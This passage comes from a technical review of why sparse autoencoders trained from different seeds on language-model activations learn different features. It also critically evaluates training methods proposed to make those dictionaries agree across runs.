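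An SAE with more latents than dimensions can't pass this test exactly when k is 2 or more. The encoder would have to recover latent i's strength correctly whatever the strengths of the other active latents. Latent i's encoder row would then have to be perpendicular to every decoder vector except its own, and at most d latents can meet that condition in a d-dimensional space. The dictionary may still satisfy the spark condition, which depends only on the decoder. But the round trip can only be approximate, and the theorem doesn't establish how much agreement an approximate round trip guarantees. Song and colleagues therefore describe high agreement on language models as empirical evidence of approximate consistency and claim no guarantee.

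The theorem guarantees the same dictionary only for two runs that have the right width and sparsity and both reproduce well-covered data perfectly. If the dictionaries differ, at least one of these conditions has failed. With synthetic data, researchers can break the conditions deliberately because they know the true features.

### A dictionary of the right size

In the 50,000-point experiment, Song and colleagues drew 16 random directions in eight dimensions. They made each data point by adding up three randomly chosen directions, each scaled by a random draw from a normal distribution. They trained SAEs with exactly 16 latents from five seeds. The TopK SAEs, with k set to the true value of 3, reached a GT-MCC (the average cosine between learned and true directions) of 0.97. Standard SAEs reached 0.72 during training and then fell to 0.63. For both types, agreement between runs closely tracked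 how well the SAEs recovered the true features.

The TopK result is good evidence that training can find the unique dictionary from different starting points, at least in a problem this small. The standard SAE's score of 0.63 is close to chance. In eight dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of almost 0.3, and the best one-to-one pairing of two random sets of 16 directions would average about 0.6. The standard SAEs may have learned hardly any of the true features.

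The standard SAEs may also have been at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to the sparsity rule. Feature strengths drawn from a normal distribution are negative half the time, and a ReLU latent can't be negative. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proof keeps the sign of each value, although their general description of TopK applies a ReLU first. If the synthetic TopK SAEs kept signs, they could represent a feature in both directions with one latent, while the standard SAEs would have needed two.

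Another experiment varied k when the true number of active features was 8, with 40 features and 40 latents. Recovery was best at k = 8 and dropped sharply for smaller values but slowly for larger ones, so Song and colleagues advise erring on the high side, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, when the true sparsity is uncertain. But the data have only eight dimensions, so any eight independent directions can reproduce every point, and the spark condition allows a k of at most 4. The uniqueness theorem therefore can't explain the peak at 8.

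### Too many latents, or too few

When the width doesn't fit the number of features, recovery and agreement can come apart. Song and colleagues used k = 8 in the last two rows of this table:

| True features | Latents | Recovery of true features | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about the same |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With twice as many latents as features, the SAE learns nearly every feature but represents many of them more than once. The recovery score includes only the best 80 of the 160 latents, while the agreement score includes all of them. Suppose run A has two latents for yellow and one for closing brackets, and run B has one for yellow and two for brackets. One-to-one matching pairs the extra yellow latent in A with the extra bracket latent in B, even though both runs learned both features.

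Duplicates probably account for little of the disagreement on language models. Nearest-neighbour matching would pair every duplicate with a good partner, so if duplicates caused much of the disagreement, it should give a much higher overlap than one-to-one matching. In trained SAEs of equal width, the two methods give almost the same overlap, and Lim and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates in their dictionaries.

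With ten features for every latent, the SAE can't represent them all, and recovery and agreement both fall. In a nearly identical experiment, for which Song and colleagues give the number of dimensions as 20, recovery was 0.74 and agreement 0.62. Here too, much of each score could arise by chance. Eighty random directions in 20 dimensions would score about 0.67 for recovery against the best of 800 others, and about 0.52 for agreement with another random 80. An SAE this short of capacity has learned something, but its scores are only about 0.07 and 0.10 above chance.

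In a variation on that experiment, Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into groups and built each data point from a single group. As the number of groups rose from 1 to 100, agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.67 while recovery stayed near 0.74. Co-occurrence patterns among features can apparently lead different runs to learn more of the same features, even when the runs can't represent all of them.

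### Common features get most of the latents

Words and concepts in real text vary widely in frequency. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten equal groups and drew the groups with probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. They trained SAEs with 80 latents and counted how many went to each group. The number of latents per group grew faster than the group's frequency, roughly in proportion to that frequency raised to the power 1.34.

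By that formula, the most common group supplies 34% of the data and gets about 36 of the 80 latents. The rarest supplies 3.4% and gets fewer than two. Song and colleagues infer that one SAE can have more latents than it needs for common concepts and too few for rare ones. In this experiment, even the most common group has too few, with about 36 latents for 80 features, so the groups differ only in how severe the shortage is.

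A larger version of the synthetic data had 400,000 features in 50,000 groups, with a long tail of extremely rare ones. In SAEs with 80 or 160 latents, a latent's frequency barely predicted how well it matched across runs. With 1,000 latents, and more clearly with 10,000, the more frequent latents matched better, as they do in the Pythia SAEs.

Widening an SAE can increase the number of recurring features while shrinking their share of the dictionary, as happened in most of the layers where Gerasimov and colleagues varied the width. One explanation is that some of the extra latents go to common features that previously lacked room, and runs then agree on them, while others go to rarer features, which different runs learn less reliably.

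### Different axes for the same plane

Apart from capacity problems, runs may diverge because features lie so close together in activation space that the data don't determine a single set of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that this explains many of the latents that fail to recur.

In the simplest case, run A has three latents in a plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and run B has three in the same plane, at 60°, 180° and 300°. With k = 2 and activations that can't be negative, either run can reproduce any point in the plane exactly, using the two latents on either side of it. A token at 30° with length 1 takes strengths of 1.15 and 0.58 from the latents at 0° and 120° in run A, and the same strengths from the latents at 60° and 300° in run B. For this token, the runs have the same reconstruction error, number of firing latents and L1 penalty. Yet every latent is 60° from its nearest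 counterpart in the other run, a cosine of 0.5, so the overlap at a threshold of 0.7 is zero.

The data could favour one run's directions over the other's. If the tokens all lie at 0°, 120° or 240°, run A needs one latent for each token and run B needs two. When two latents can fire per token (k = 2), both runs still reconstruct the tokens perfectly. At k = 1, run B loses three quarters of each token's squared length, so training would push it towards run A's directions. A tighter limit on firing latents therefore reduces the seed's effect on which directions a run learns.

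This picture is consistent with the uniqueness theorem. Three features in one plane violate the spark condition for k = 2, so the theorem does not guarantee that they are unique. Other features in the same dictionary may be well separated and recur reliably.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such regions in their 96 GPT-2 runs, starting with the effective rank of the decoder vectors. They compared equal numbers of unstable and stable features, since a larger set could have a higher rank just because of its size. Out of 768 dimensions, the effective rank was 450 to 500 (59% to 65%) for the unstable features and about 620 (80%) for the stable ones. The difference is consistent across runs, but 450 dimensions is far more than the two of a plane.

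Next they tested whether the region recurs. They took the r directions that best summarise the unstable decoder vectors of run a, and measured how much of the squared length of run s's unstable vectors these directions capture:

captured share = ‖PₐXₛ‖² / ‖Xₛ‖²

Here Xₛ holds the unstable decoder vectors of run s as columns, and Pₐ projects them onto the r directions from run a. On average across pairs of runs, the directions from another run captured nearly as much of these vectors as the run's own best r directions. The plotted curves are close for both unstable and stable features.

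This result rules out that unstable latents are independent random directions in every run. It is weaker evidence that they lie in a special region, because all 96 SAEs learned from the same activations, and those activations vary more along some directions than others, whichever latents one selects.

In a more direct test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell from a latent's decoder vector alone whether the latent was unstable, then applied it to a different run. They scored it by F1, which combines how often its "unstable" labels are right with the share of unstable latents it finds. The score levelled off at 0.73 when "unstable" meant never recurring and 0.67 under a looser cut-off of 10%, and it was almost the same on the new run. Labelling every latent unstable would score only about 0.2, because so few are. Unstable latents therefore point into recognisable parts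 of activation space, and those parts are the same from run to run.

### A toy model with a crowded plane

Gerasimov and colleagues also built synthetic data with a known region of crowded features. The dictionary had 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in generic directions and the other 20 all lying in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features, and the SAEs were TopK with k = 8. The 80 generic features recurred in nearly every run and matched the true directions almost perfectly, while the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25. They found the same gap when they changed k or the number of dimensions in the crowded region.

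Crowding is enough to produce unstable latents alongside stable ones in the same dictionary. The model doesn't show how often this happens in GPT-2, where the unstable region has hundreds of dimensions instead of two.

The figure of 0.25 is also oddly low for a plane. If 20 latents were spread around a plane in each run, nearly every one would have a neighbour within 46° in the other run and would count as a match at 0.7. Most of these latents must therefore point partly out of the plane or bunch together in a few directions that change with the seed. The other measurements on the toy model are consistent with this. The region these latents span was more similar across runs than chance would predict and had a lower effective rank than the region of the generic features, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't report that the SAEs recovered the plane exactly.

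The true directions were still present in the SAEs' reconstruction error. For data points on which exactly one unstable latent fired, Gerasimov and colleagues added the reconstruction error to that latent's decoder vector. If the SAE has the generic features right, the sum should be close to one of the true features in the plane. They clustered these sums and replaced the unstable decoder vectors with the cluster centres, which were considerably closer to the true features. The procedure relied on knowing how many features lay in the plane. When they fixed the new vectors and retrained the encoder, the explained variance did not improve, so the training loss did not favour the true directions.

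### Concepts that fill a curved surface

Some concepts may not have a definite direction of their own, unlike the features in the crowded plane. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, years, temperatures and colours lie along smooth curved shapes, with neighbouring values next to each other. Moving an activation along such a shape gradually changes the model's output, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday, which suggests that the model uses the shape rather than just happening to produce it.

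An SAE can represent a surface like this in two ways. A small fixed group of latents can span the whole space that contains it, with their strengths giving the position on the surface. Or many latents can tile the surface, each firing on its own patch. Neither way is unique, because rotating the spanning directions or shifting the tiles leaves the surface unchanged. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that different seeds may give different but equally valid decompositions.

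Experiments on single SAEs support the general picture. In synthetic data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, TopK SAEs came closest to using compact groups of latents at k = 4. At lower k, the SAE split shapes across unrelated latents, and at higher k, many redundant latents fired for each point. On Llama, none of five SAE types used compact groups. Reconstructing a shape took many more latents than the shape has dimensions, and individual latents covered overlapping parts of it. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others responded to the decade.

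The step from there to seeds is an argument, since the main experiments don't compare runs, and the usual matching rule complicates it. Take a concept arranged in a circle around the origin and a run that tiles it with n evenly spaced latents. However another run shifts its tiles, no latent can be more than 180/n degrees from its nearest counterpart:

| Latents on the circle | Largest possible angle | Smallest possible cosine |
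|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60° | 0.50 |
| 4 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 12 | 15° | 0.97 |

With four or more latents, every latent has a match at a threshold of 0.7, so days of the week would look perfectly stable even though the latents' positions were arbitrary. Shifted latents can only cause mismatches when there are too few to cover the surface closely, which happens more easily in higher dimensions. In ten dimensions, a single latent is within 46° of less than 1% of all directions, so a run would need well over a hundred latents to leave no gaps.

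Bhalla and colleagues also found that decoder vectors don't reliably show which latents belong together. Grouping latents by decoder cosine failed to separate colours, days and temperatures, while grouping them by which latents fire together separated them well. If their account is right, a fair comparison of two runs would match groups of latents by the surfaces they cover.

### Getting stuck

Paulo and Belrose attribute the divergence to the non-convex loss, which lets each run settle near its starting weights. Hillar and Sommer also say that non-convexity makes it hard to prove that training converges. This explanation is compatible with the uniqueness theorem, because there could be exactly one dictionary with zero error and many others where training gets stuck.

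The synthetic tests suggest that getting stuck isn't inevitable, since the small TopK SAEs found nearly the true dictionary from all five starts. The standard SAEs in the same test seem to have had a different problem, because they moved away from the true features late in training. Their loss was presumably still falling then, in which case lowering it led them to a wrong dictionary. Neither result is strong evidence about an SAE with 16,384 latents, which has far more ways to get stuck.

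### Predictions and measurements

Each mechanism implies something about how agreement should change with an SAE's settings. Its proponents state only some of these predictions, and the rest follow from the mechanism:

| Explanation | More latents | Higher k | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width doesn't fit the number of features | Agreement rises, then falls | Best near the true sparsity | Rises, slowly for rare features |
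| Features crowd into a shared subspace | No clear direction | Falls | Levels off below full agreement |
| Concepts fill curved surfaces | Rises where the surface has few dimensions | Falls once latents become redundant | Levels off below full agreement |
| Training gets stuck in local optima | No clear direction | No clear direction | Levels off below full agreement |

The measurements on k support the accounts in which several dictionaries fit equally well. Agreement between TopK SAEs falls as k rises on both GPT-2 and Pythia, as the example of the plane suggests. But on Gemma, agreement rose with k to a peak at k = 80, which looks more like the result for synthetic SAEs with too few active latents. Local optima alone predict neither pattern. Besides dead latents, the spark condition may have contributed to the collapse that Lim and colleagues saw on Pythia-70m at k = 256, the highest value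 the condition permits for that model.

The effect of width is harder to interpret. Adding latents sharply reduced the unstable share in an early layer of GPT-2 and of Pythia-160M, but increased it in most other layers. Only the capacity account allows for both results, if early layers are in the range where stability still rises with width. But nobody knows how many features a layer has, so the account could fit almost any result after the fact. An independent estimate of that number would make it testable.

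With longer training, the stable share on GPT-2 keeps rising and the unstable share levels off at about 8%. The slow rise is consistent with rare features needing more data. The remaining 8% could come from ties between equivalent dictionaries or from runs stuck in different optima, and the curve doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Unstable latents from different runs lie in the same region of activation space. This favours ties, because runs stuck at unrelated points have no obvious reason to share a region. Attempts to rebuild missing latents are some evidence against ties. If two runs use different axes for the same region, combinations of one run's latents should recover much of what the other run's latents do. On GPT-2, Yeung's combinations of four latents rebuilt few of the missing latents. Four is very few for a region with hundreds of dimensions, but Li's combinations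 of all the latents did no better on image models.

One could distinguish the two explanations by matching the latents of two runs, moving gradually from one dictionary to the other, and measuring the loss along the way. In the plane, run A can rotate into run B without increasing the error at any angle. If the loss also stays flat between two real SAEs, they differ by a free choice of axes. If it rises and then falls, a loss barrier separates them, and each run is stuck in its own local minimum.

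## Training methods meant to raise agreement

An agreement score can rise without the features becoming more reproducible. If two runs start from the same dictionary and barely change it during training, their features match almost perfectly regardless of the data. Most methods for making SAEs agree add a constraint or change the starting point, so a higher score may come from the method rather than from the language model. A dispute over one method, the Archetypal SAE, centres on this problem.

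### The Archetypal SAE and its starting dictionary

The decoder vectors of an ordinary SAE can point in any direction. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, instead require each one to be a weighted average of real activations. There are too many activations to average directly, so Fel and colleagues group them into 32,000 clusters with the k-means algorithm and use the cluster centres. A relaxed version lets each decoder vector move a short distance away from its average:

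D = WC + Λ

The rows of C are the cluster centres. Each row of W holds one latent's weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The rows of Λ are the small offsets, and the rows of D are the decoder vectors.

Fel and colleagues argue that freely learned decoder vectors can end up in directions unrelated to the data, and that restricting them to averages of real activations prevents this. They trained SAEs on the image model DINOv2 with four seeds per method. The average cosine of one-to-one pairs was 0.927 for the relaxed Archetypal SAE and 0.542 for TopK, with explained variances of 89.3% and 89.5%. The relaxed Archetypal SAE thus seems to greatly increase agreement with almost no loss of explained variance.

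Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that these runs did not start independently. Training begins with W as the identity matrix and Λ at zero, so the starting decoder vectors are the cluster centres, which are the same for every seed. The encoders start differently, but the agreement score compares only decoders.

To test whether the constraint makes runs converge, Brzozowski and Chung tracked pairs of runs on layer 6 of Pythia-160m over 50 million tokens. They measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run. For ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts, the distance fell to about 0.17. For Archetypal SAEs with the usual shared start, it stayed at zero. When Brzozowski and Chung instead drew the Archetypal SAEs' starting weights and offsets at random, the distance fell from 0.88 to only 0.35, so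 the constrained runs ended further apart than the ordinary ones.

They also gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same cluster centres as its starting dictionary, with no constraint during training. The distances here are averages over one-to-one pairs:

| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia-160m: distance | Pythia-160m: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
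| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, started from cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

Shared initialization alone produces more agreement than the full method. On Pythia, the Archetypal SAE raises the average cosine similarity only from 0.80 to 0.83 and lowers explained variance from 0.937 to 0.758. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried the method on text activations and could not get competitive reconstruction.

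These experiments are small, with image data from a single class, rabbits, and language data from one layer of one model. The random-start test may also have disadvantaged the Archetypal SAE, because a random average of many cluster centres tends to lie near the overall mean, far from any particular cluster. A better test would compute new centres for each run from a separate sample of activations. If those runs still agreed, starting from cluster centres would genuinely improve reproducibility, with or without the constraint.

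The dispute is only about agreement between runs. Fel and colleagues also tested whether SAEs could separate the objects in collages of four images. On DINOv2, the relaxed Archetypal SAE had an accuracy of 0.945, compared with 0.814 for TopK. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the constraint has such benefits.

### How a common mean inflates cosines

Brzozowski and Chung's second objection concerns the cosine itself. A language model's activations are not centred on zero, so cluster centres all contain the average activation as a common component. Suppose this component makes up a share m of the squared length of two unit vectors, and the remaining parts have a cosine of s. The full vectors then have a cosine of

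m + (1 − m)s

For unrelated vectors, s is close to zero and the cosine is close to m. Brzozowski and Chung found that the average cosine between pairs of cluster centres was 0.362 on Pythia and 0.298 on DINOv2. Subtracting the mean activation first reduced both to almost exactly zero.

With m = 0.36, two vectors pass a threshold of 0.7 if the rest of their content has a cosine of 0.53. The inflation shrinks as vectors become more alike. If the DINOv2 value of 0.298 applied to the Archetypal SAE's score of 0.927, removing the common component would only lower the score to about 0.90. The shared start therefore explains that score much better than the common mean does.

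It is also unclear whether the published score is inflated in this way. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised each coordinate of the activations, which would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying code library. Ordinary SAEs are less prone to this problem because their decoder bias can represent the mean, so the decoder vectors can represent departures from it.

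### What would count as evidence

To show that a method raises agreement, researchers need runs with independently chosen starting dictionaries. Plotting the distance between runs during training, as Brzozowski and Chung do, makes it obvious when runs started from the same dictionary. Researchers should also say whether the runs used the training text in the same order. Paulo and Belrose kept the order fixed, and Brzozowski and Chung conclude from the public code that Song and colleagues did too.

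As in comparisons between SAE types, SAEs trained with and without the method should have similar sparsity and explained variance, and researchers should report how many latents are dead. A method that revives dead latents can raise average agreement over the whole dictionary without improving agreement among live latents. A method that leaves more latents dead can raise the percentage of live latents that recur while reducing the number that do.

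A training constraint can force SAEs to agree regardless of what the language model has learned, so researchers need a control for this. For example, SAEs with a fixed list of decoder vectors would score 100% on any model. One useful control is to apply the method to data without the structure it is supposed to find. In the experiments on image models, Li trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, then tried to match latents from the real SAEs to latents from these. If a training method produced equally high agreement on such vectors, the agreement would not be evidence of learned features.

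### Weight regularisation

Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights to the usual loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

Their decoder vectors always have length 1, so ‖D‖² is constant and the penalty affects only the encoder. Training then shrinks an encoder row towards zero if the row adds more to the penalty than it takes off the reconstruction error.

They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70m, using three seeds and values of k from 40 to 320. The table compares λ = 0 with λ = 10⁻⁴:

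| Measure | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features, among live latents | under 2% | about 35% |
| Decoder match above 0.7 | under 10% | about 50% |
| Mean max cosine, among live latents | at most 0.32 | about 0.7 |

These gains come with the loss of about 90% of the dictionary. At k = 40, the penalised SAE has 1,699 live latents, compared with 16,384 in the ordinary one. The penalised SAE therefore has about 600 shared features, compared with at most 330 without the penalty. By decoder match, the number of shared features seems to fall from perhaps 1,600 to 850, assuming the decoder-match percentage also covers only live latents.

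Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features. They have not trained one for comparison, so the results show that dictionaries with fewer surviving latents agree better across runs, but not that the penalty is the best way to get one.

The unpenalised SAEs also have unusually low agreement across runs. In Lim and colleagues' narrower SAEs, trained on the same layer of the same model without any weight penalty, 64% of the latents had a match in both of two other runs. The penalty might help much less with a training recipe that already produces high agreement.

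To measure reconstruction, Jedryszek and Crook plot how well Pythia predicts text when the SAE's reconstructed activations replace the originals, alongside three other benchmark scores. Settings with a penalty often offer one of the best trade-offs among the four scores, but Jedryszek and Crook do not compare agreement at equal reconstruction.

Steering was also tested by adding a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations during text generation and checking whether the text changed as the latent's description suggested. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% with the penalty. However, 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE were excluded because they had no valid description. Counting them as failures would lower its rate to 8.0%.

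### Aligned training

In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung propose their own way to make runs agree. They start from the relation between a latent's encoder row eᵢ and its decoder vector dᵢ. If an activation is exactly three times dᵢ, one would expect the latent to fire at a strength of 3. Leaving biases aside, this happens when

eᵢ · dᵢ = 1

In existing SAEs, this product is near 1 for many latents and near 0 for many others. Latents with higher values tend to have closer matches in a larger SAE (correlation 0.65) and somewhat better descriptions (correlation 0.32).

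Aligned training makes the product equal 1 for every latent. Instead of training eᵢ directly, it trains a free vector vᵢ and then adds the right amount of the decoder vector:

eᵢ = vᵢ + ((1 − vᵢ · dᵢ) / ‖dᵢ‖²) dᵢ

For example, if dᵢ = (1, 0) and vᵢ = (0.3, 0.4), their dot product is 0.3. The formula adds 0.7 times dᵢ to vᵢ, which gives eᵢ = (1, 0.4), whose dot product with dᵢ is 1. The formula does not constrain the second component of eᵢ, so the encoder can respond to directions that the decoder does not write to. An older method, weight tying, makes the encoder row and decoder vector identical, and Brzozowski and Chung find that it worsens reconstruction.

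The comparison used TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents and k = 20 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. From early on, the average cosine similarity between nearest neighbours was higher with aligned training, and the gap widened as training continued. The paper plots the curves but gives no numerical values, so the size of the gain is hard to compare with other methods.

Aligning ReLU SAEs improves their reconstruction. On both Pythia-160M and Gemma, at three widths, aligned SAEs explain more variance and preserve more of the language model's predictive ability. Most runs used 50 million tokens, but the reconstruction advantage remained in a test with 500 million.

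Any decoder vector has encoder rows that satisfy the constraint, so every possible dictionary is still available. The constraint therefore does not force two decoders to agree, and aligned training cannot rule out the different choices of axes described in the previous section. The constraint fixes only one of the 2,304 numbers in each of Gemma's encoder rows, although Brzozowski and Chung write that it removes rotational freedom. Better agreement must come mainly from how training proceeds.

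Fewer dead latents could explain part of the gain in agreement. About 20% of latents were dead in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, and aligned training reduced this almost to zero. The agreement test used a different SAE type and width, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from having fewer dead latents. Averaging agreement over live latents alone would show how much.

### Ordered latents

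An ordinary SAE's latents have no fixed order. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, try to give every run the same order, in the hope that this also makes runs learn the same features. Their Ordered SAE has to reconstruct activations with only its first ℓ latents, for many values of ℓ:

loss = Σℓ p(ℓ) · (reconstruction error using latents 1 to ℓ)

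Here p(ℓ) is the weight given to each length. The first latent is included in every reconstruction and the last only in the one that uses the whole dictionary, so training tends to put the most useful features first. Matryoshka SAEs use the same idea with only a few lengths, which leaves the order within each group arbitrary.

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that this loss recovers the true features in order of frequency if the features are non-negative and meet the spark condition. The theorem fails in a simple case. Suppose 60% of data points lie in one direction and 40% in another, all have length 1, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.9. Only one latent may fire at a time, and the loss gives equal weight to reconstructions using the first latent alone and using both. The true dictionary makes no error with both latents but loses 40% of the data with only the first, for an average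 loss of 0.2. If the first latent instead points midway between the two directions and fires on every point, the error is 0.05 in both cases, so the average loss is lower than with the true features.

The proof relies on the false assumption that any remaining error must be correlated with the last latent's activations. Training can remove that correlation without removing the error.

In synthetic data, Ordered SAEs still did well. Wang and colleagues generated 100 features in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time and some features much more common than others:

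| SAE type | Agreement between runs | Recovery of true features | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed lengths | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random lengths | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.007 |

The Ordered SAEs match the true features much more closely than they match each other. Independent errors would produce this gap, because two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.81 with a true feature would then have a cosine of about 0.81² = 0.66 with each other. The TopK runs match each other more closely than they match the true features, so they must share some errors.

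This success may not carry over to language models. In the synthetic runs, Wang and colleagues froze latents one by one during training, but they did not do this on Gemma. In another synthetic test, based on one by Song and colleagues, the Ordered SAEs agreed about as well as the best other types but had a higher reconstruction loss.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Wang and colleagues compared Ordered and Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents and k = 80, using nine seeds. Latents appeared in a more consistent order in the Ordered SAEs, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. Their early latents also matched better, but the advantage over the Matryoshka version with random lengths disappeared when the comparison was extended from the first 1,024 latents to the first 2,048. Over the whole dictionary, the Ordered SAEs agreed less across seeds than either Matryoshka version.

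On Pythia-70m, the advantage disappeared after about the first 128 latents, and the Matryoshka version with fixed lengths agreed more than the Ordered SAE. Ordering made reconstruction slightly worse on Gemma, so Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar losses. They did not include ordinary TopK SAEs in the Gemma comparison. Song and colleagues found that TopK agreed far more than Matryoshka on the same layer, so agreeing more than Matryoshka on the early latents is a weak test.

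As with the Archetypal SAE, a shared starting point raised agreement in a further test on Pythia. When two Ordered SAEs had the same seed but trained on different text collections, their average agreement rose to 0.8 and their latents were in nearly the same order. Wang and colleagues suspect that the late latents hardly moved from their starting positions, and a comparison with the untrained SAEs supports this. The late latents receive little training because they take part in few of the reconstructions, so their agreement under a shared seed comes mostly from their starting weights.

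### A dictionary pooled from many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues collect the features that several runs have in common instead of changing how one SAE trains. They go through the decoder vectors of the source SAEs in turn and keep a vector only if its cosine similarity with every vector already kept is below 0.7. They then estimate how often each remaining feature recurs, use the 16,384 that recur most often as the starting dictionary of a new SAE, and train it on about 2 million tokens.

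Gerasimov and colleagues' plots show that the new SAE has almost the same explained variance as an ordinary one, which scores 0.892 in their main GPT-2 experiment. The plots also show that its share of unstable latents falls as the number of source runs grows, and that a modest number of runs is enough for stable latents to dominate. As a check, they built another SAE from the features that recurred least. After the same brief training, it reconstructed activations worse than an SAE with random starting weights.

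They also compared the pooled SAE with an ordinary TopK SAE on SAEBench, a set of standard tests. Higher is better in every row:

| Test | What it measures | Ordinary | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a single latent identifies a concept | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic interpretation | How well descriptions predict firing | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing latents rids a classifier of an unwanted cue | 0.269 | 0.258 |
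| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing latents affects one concept and spares others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The two gains and the loss on removing unwanted cues are small, but the last score falls by about 16%. Without error margins, it is hard to tell which of these differences would recur.

The pooled SAE is stable largely because Gerasimov and colleagues chose features that recur. This is a sensible way to build a dictionary, but it does not show that training now finds the same features from any starting point. Some features became less stable during the final training, which they take as evidence that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction.

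The pooled dictionary also can't be filled with highly stable features alone, because only about half of an ordinary run's latents are stable and those are largely the same from run to run. The rest must be less reliable features, and in one example the selected features had reappearance probabilities as low as about 0.3. A direct test of the method would split the source runs into two groups, build a pooled SAE from each, and match the features of the two SAEs.

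The main drawback is computing time, since ten source runs of a billion tokens each take as much training as one run of ten billion. But about 8% of the latents in that longer run were still unstable, so the extra computation may be better used for pooling if agreement is the goal. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that a single training run can match this stability without worse reconstruction.

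### Other approaches

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train two SAEs in parallel and encourage them to learn similar features, on the premise that a feature found by both is more likely to be real. Their synthetic data had 512 features in 256 dimensions, with 36 active at a time, and they gave the SAEs the correct width and k. The method doubles the compute needed for training. Because training rewards agreement within a pair, that agreement cannot serve as independent evidence. A fair test would compare SAEs from two separately trained pairs.

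*FaithfulSAE* instead trains SAEs on text that the language model generates itself, on the theory that unfamiliar text makes SAEs less stable. On Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, SAEs trained this way shared more features between seeds than those trained on instruction data or a mixture of datasets. Text from the model itself also worked better than text from another Pythia model. But unfamiliar text does not always have a large effect. In Cho's experiments on GPT-2, SAEs from two seeds agreed about as well on children's stories as on general web text.

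Gerasimov and colleagues describe a third method, from *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) by Chen, Sheen and colleagues. It assigns latents to groups with different target firing rates. Training brings each latent close to its group's rate by lowering its encoder bias if it fires too often and raising the bias if it fires too rarely. This could increase agreement between runs by reserving latents for rare features, which ordinary SAEs reproduce less reliably, and by keeping latents from dying.

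Ordinary reconstruction loss gives little weight to directions in which activations vary only slightly, and unstable features may lie in such directions. Gerasimov and colleagues changed the loss to give those directions more weight, which reduced the share of unstable latents but substantially worsened explained variance.

Ensembling keeps the features of several SAEs. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gadgil, Lin and Lee use two standard techniques, bagging and boosting. Bagging combines SAEs with different random starts. In general, boosting trains each new model on the errors of the earlier ones. Simple bagging joins the dictionaries without removing duplicates or unstable features, unlike the pooling method of Gerasimov and colleagues.

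Bagging can raise nearest-neighbour overlap just by making the dictionary larger. A latent that reappears in 20% of runs has an 83% chance of a match somewhere in an ensemble of eight (1 − 0.8⁸), even though the individual runs are no more consistent. A fair test would therefore compare the overlap between two ensembles with the overlap between two single SAEs, each with as many latents as a whole ensemble.
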